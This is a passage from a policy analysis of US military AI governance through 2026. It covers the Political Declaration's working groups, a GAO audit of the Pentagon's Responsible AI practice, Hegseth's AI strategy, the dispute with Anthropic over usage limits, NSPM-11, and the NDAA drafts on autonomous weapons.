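The endorsers held their first plenary at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense reported that 46 endorsing governments and 14 observer countries attended, and that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach, including the AI Ethical Principles. An official from the CDAO took delegates through DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide to putting the principles into practice. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described their own policies.

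The University of Maryland reported that unintended bias came up repeatedly, including the danger that biased data could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants. In combat, this risk falls under the "equitable" principle, for which Directive 3000.09 has no specific test.

The endorsers then divided the measures among three working groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
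- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took training, auditable documentation and appropriate care.
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The groups were to spend a year gathering views before a second plenary in 2025. There appears to be no public record that it took place.

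### A first standard, or a substitute for a treaty?

Supporters saw the Declaration as something states could agree on quickly and build on later. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) acknowledged that it was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed set of rules, but called it a blueprint for a growing consensus. Critics judged it against the binding law they wanted on autonomous weapons. On the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the proposal as a positive signal but judged it inadequate to address the risks of such weapons.

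The supporters were right about speed, since the Declaration gained 54 endorsers in 13 months, while talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, have gone on for more than a decade. Those talks work by consensus, so one country can block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

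States agreed to the Declaration quickly partly because it asked little of them. It does not ban any weapon, whereas many treaty supporters prefer a two-tier approach, which the research institute SIPRI described as banning some lethal autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. A state could field an autonomous weapon that targets people and still follow all ten measures, as long as it tested the weapon, trained its operators, had senior officials oversee it and complied with the law of war. The Declaration's claim to set a common standard is also weak while China, Russia, India and Israel have not endorsed it.

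Whether the Declaration has served as a substitute for a treaty depends on the country. Under its text, endorsers' work is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and Austria acted accordingly. It led one of the Declaration's working groups while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it joined six other countries, including Ireland, another early endorser, in proposing treaty negotiations. The Declaration and a treaty would also differ in scope, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would not regulate a biased promotion model or an intelligence tool.

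The critics' suspicion fits the United States better. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries backed binding rules at the Geneva talks, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. This doesn't show that the Declaration caused the deadlock, since Russia never endorsed it and, by the same account, did the most to weaken the outcome. Still, the United States has rejected binding rules while leaving its own voluntary alternative with little visible support.

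### The United States in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the United States endorsed the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, and voted for a UN resolution on military AI. The Trump administration reversed both positions. In October 2025 the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

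Ten days later the committee approved a new version of the military AI resolution by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution mostly asked states to pursue discussions and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026. US diplomats objected that it risked leading towards a "global governance regime".

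They also used the AI Ethical Principles to defend the vote. The United States' *Explanation of vote* called the country the "gold standard" for military AI, saying its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. In 2023 American diplomats had offered other states commitments modelled on these policies, and two years later they cited them as a reason the United States did not need the UN's involvement. They said they welcomed engagement outside the UN, which could describe the Declaration, but they didn't mention it.

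The United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the General Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This demand is close to the clause that the United States proposed in February 2023 and then dropped. But the resolution covered whole command and communications systems and tied the demand to nuclear disarmament, so the vote doesn't prove that the United States has given up on human control. France, Russia and the United Kingdom also voted no.

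Neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome document of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries attending endorsed it, and that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some hesitate. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the number of endorsers rose from 35 to 40 within weeks, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document.

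The United States does not appear to have publicly withdrawn from the Declaration or reaffirmed it in 2025 or 2026. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, after the A Coruña summit, that the United States was stepping back from leadership. They suggested that the REAIM summits could take over some of the training and capacity building "previously done" under the Declaration, which implies that at least part of that work had stopped.

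## Have the principles constrained what the Pentagon does?

There appears to be no public case of DoD cancelling, delaying or redesigning a system because of the AI Ethical Principles. That doesn't prove the principles had no effect, because DoD rarely discusses in public the decisions they might influence. The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It began examining Responsible AI at the Pentagon in September 2024 and published its report on 14 October 2026.

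### Ten systems out of 378

GAO surveyed 10 DoD components and asked each about one use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), these were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Special Operations and Cyber commands, and three agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. The systems included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with little supervision). DoD had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher.

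The components answered between June and August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gave these results:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six organisational goals that Hicks set in 2021.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.
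- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

The tenets are different from the principles, so an office that reported no requirements linked to the tenets may still have had some that serve the principles. A target recogniser, for example, could have a strict limit on false alarms, which the "reliable" principle would call for, without anyone having linked that limit to a tenet. Some of the 10 systems may also still have been in development, since the question about monitoring was about future deployment, and a project at an early stage may not have formal requirements yet. But one of the tenets is to put Responsible AI into formal requirements, and four years after Hicks set it, four of the 10 offices reported no such requirements.

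The four offices that had identified no operational risks are more worrying than the six that had identified some, because looking for these risks is part of Responsible AI.

GAO cautioned that the survey cannot be generalised, so it doesn't show that 40 per cent of the Pentagon's AI lacks such requirements. But DoD's principles apply to all its AI, so even a few exceptions show that the department doesn't put them into practice consistently. The offices reported on themselves and had little reason to make themselves look bad, so their admissions are more believable than their assurances. None of their answers shows how well a system performed in use.

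An Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. The "traceable" principle calls for this transparency. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

### The office in charge

DoD authorised 10 Responsible AI posts in the CDAO in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The CDAO used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but in August 2025 DoD placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

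The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the components together since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Some of that work was also about safety, so not all such efforts stopped. The lapse began before the administration changed in January 2025, so that change can't fully explain it.

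Officials from four components told GAO about problems that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate work under the 2022 Pathway, and the Air Force had trouble finding out what other components were doing while it built its own oversight structure. By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

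GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both by email, but EconoTimes reported that GAO had set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026. DoD's agreement is therefore only weak evidence that it will act soon.

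### The January 2026 strategy

The survey predates the biggest recent change in the Pentagon's AI policy. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that orders every component to become "AI-first". It launched seven projects, including one to find new ways of fighting with AI and another to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

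Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He said commercial models improve so quickly that the military cannot rely on ones that are months or years old. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what people intend.

This argument is reasonable for office software, where a delay may well do more harm than an occasional mistake. But Hegseth applied it to military AI in general and gave no evidence about the size of either risk. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal to sort uses by risk would have avoided treating office software and riskier uses alike. The Pathway disputed the trade-off, arguing that Responsible AI speeds up adoption because people are more willing to use systems they trust.

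Hegseth then redefined Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so a supplier's terms of use may not forbid anything the law allows. Officials had 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into DoD's contracts for AI services. The CDAO had to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

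The strategy doesn't mention the five principles or Directive 3000.09. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles, so they appear to remain official policy. But the strategy affects some of the principles more than others.

It does not change "responsible" or "governable." "Traceable" also formally remains, but Hegseth made it harder to follow because he wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Air Force had already complained that its suppliers' models were opaque.

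The strategy shifts the emphasis of "equitable" from unintended bias to ideological bias. Testing whether a chatbot answers truthfully won't reveal that a target recogniser misclassifies one community's vehicles as military. An engineer who corrects a promotion model for past prejudices might also worry that superiors will call the correction ideological tuning.

The conflict with "reliable" is the most serious, because each new model needs fresh tests and a 30-day schedule leaves little time for them. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where DoD must "eliminate blockers". He may have meant obstacles to testing, but later in the same sentence he refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he saw testing as one of the obstacles.

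He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who now supervises the CDAO, sets it up. The AI Ethical Principles and the senior review are department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board might be able to waive them. But Directive 3000.09 gives the power to waive senior review to the Deputy Secretary, and there is no public sign that the board has tried to waive either the principles or the review.

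### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's demand for models without usage limits soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. DoD demanded use for "all lawful purposes", according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, DoD designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described DoD's actions in February and March as coercive and as unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

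DoD held that the government should decide how its forces use a lawful tool. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". There is also a practical worry that a supplier able to restrict its model might do so during a war.

The case for Anthropic's limits is that DoD's own rules don't include them. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, and the five principles don't mention surveillance. Without the company's terms, only the law limits surveillance. Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency, noted that nobody has settled whether companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set those limits.

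DoD's rules mostly set out how officials should make decisions and rule out very little, so they are no substitute for the two prohibitions. A supplier's terms are not a dependable safeguard either, because they bind the government only while it uses that supplier, and DoD went to other suppliers.

Neither side's rules on autonomous weapons would cover the way DoD reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. NOTUS reported that the model helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Software that suggests targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review, but the five principles still apply to it. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was reportedly labelled a military facility in outdated data. NOTUS did not report that Claude picked the target. If an AI system did use that data, investigators should be able to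 establish this under the "traceable" principle.

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in court. Bot Mutiny reports that on 13 October 2026 the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, so a smaller panel of judges had probably ruled against it. The full court does not appear to have publicly ruled on the request yet.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

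President Donald Trump addressed both the contracts and the weapons rules on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year.

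The memorandum gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. More frequent reviews make sense, since DoD took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated after six months.

As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public. DoD may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. The 2023 version still appears to apply, including the senior review and the requirement to follow the five principles.

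It is uncertain whether the next version will keep them, because NSPM-11 mentions neither. The update must fit the memorandum's policy that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Reliable" is close to the existing principle of the same name. "Controllable" is similar to "governable", since the White House defined it as the ability to monitor and correct a system. "Robust" restores an idea that DoD dropped from the Defense Innovation Board's text in 2020. It covers performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, so it is stricter than the current "reliable" principle. "Steerable", meaning that a system's internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives, is new.

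The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, although that passage is mostly about civil liberties. It contains no counterpart to "traceable", and the only bias it mentions is ideological. DoD could therefore drop two of the five principles, "traceable" and "equitable", from the directive without contradicting the president's order.

One of the memorandum's less noticed provisions gave DoD and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could strengthen the principles by giving engineers a common way to check a system, which the 2023 directive did not provide.

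Experts disagreed about how much NSPM-11 changed. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, saw more continuity than change and said that DoD had already been expected to update it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. On autonomous weapons, Horowitz's reading fits the text better, because Trump removed no specific safeguard from the directive and left DoD to decide its new content. But Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

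DoD's public comments have not made its plans clearer. A DoD official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 directive doesn't require this, so adding the requirement would be a major restriction. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what changes DoD was considering, and had received no answer when NOTUS published its article.

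### Attempts to put limits into law

Hegseth or a successor can rewrite the principles and the directive at any time, so some members of Congress want to write similar rules into law. They are mainly trying to do this through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, it would write the senior review into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. NOTUS pointed out that the draft, like the directive, doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. The draft is more specific about design, and would require weapons to have human supervision, a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. These design requirements are closer to what Danny Hillis wanted in 2019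 than anything DoD has adopted.

The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, so an inspector could check much of what the "traceable" principle requires. DoD would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

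The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that these weapons work under realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so requiring tests by law might not lead to much more testing.

The House version is weaker because it directs DoD to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. No final text appears to have been published by 5 December 2026, so none of these limits is law yet. If the Senate's provisions become law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because its authority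 covers only non-statutory requirements.

Meanwhile, DoD is preparing to buy and use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Its approved mission, as Vincent quoted it, is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention the principles or senior review.

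A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft already proposes a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. But the planners wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". DoD could therefore start expanding its autonomous forces before Congress has agreed on rules for them.
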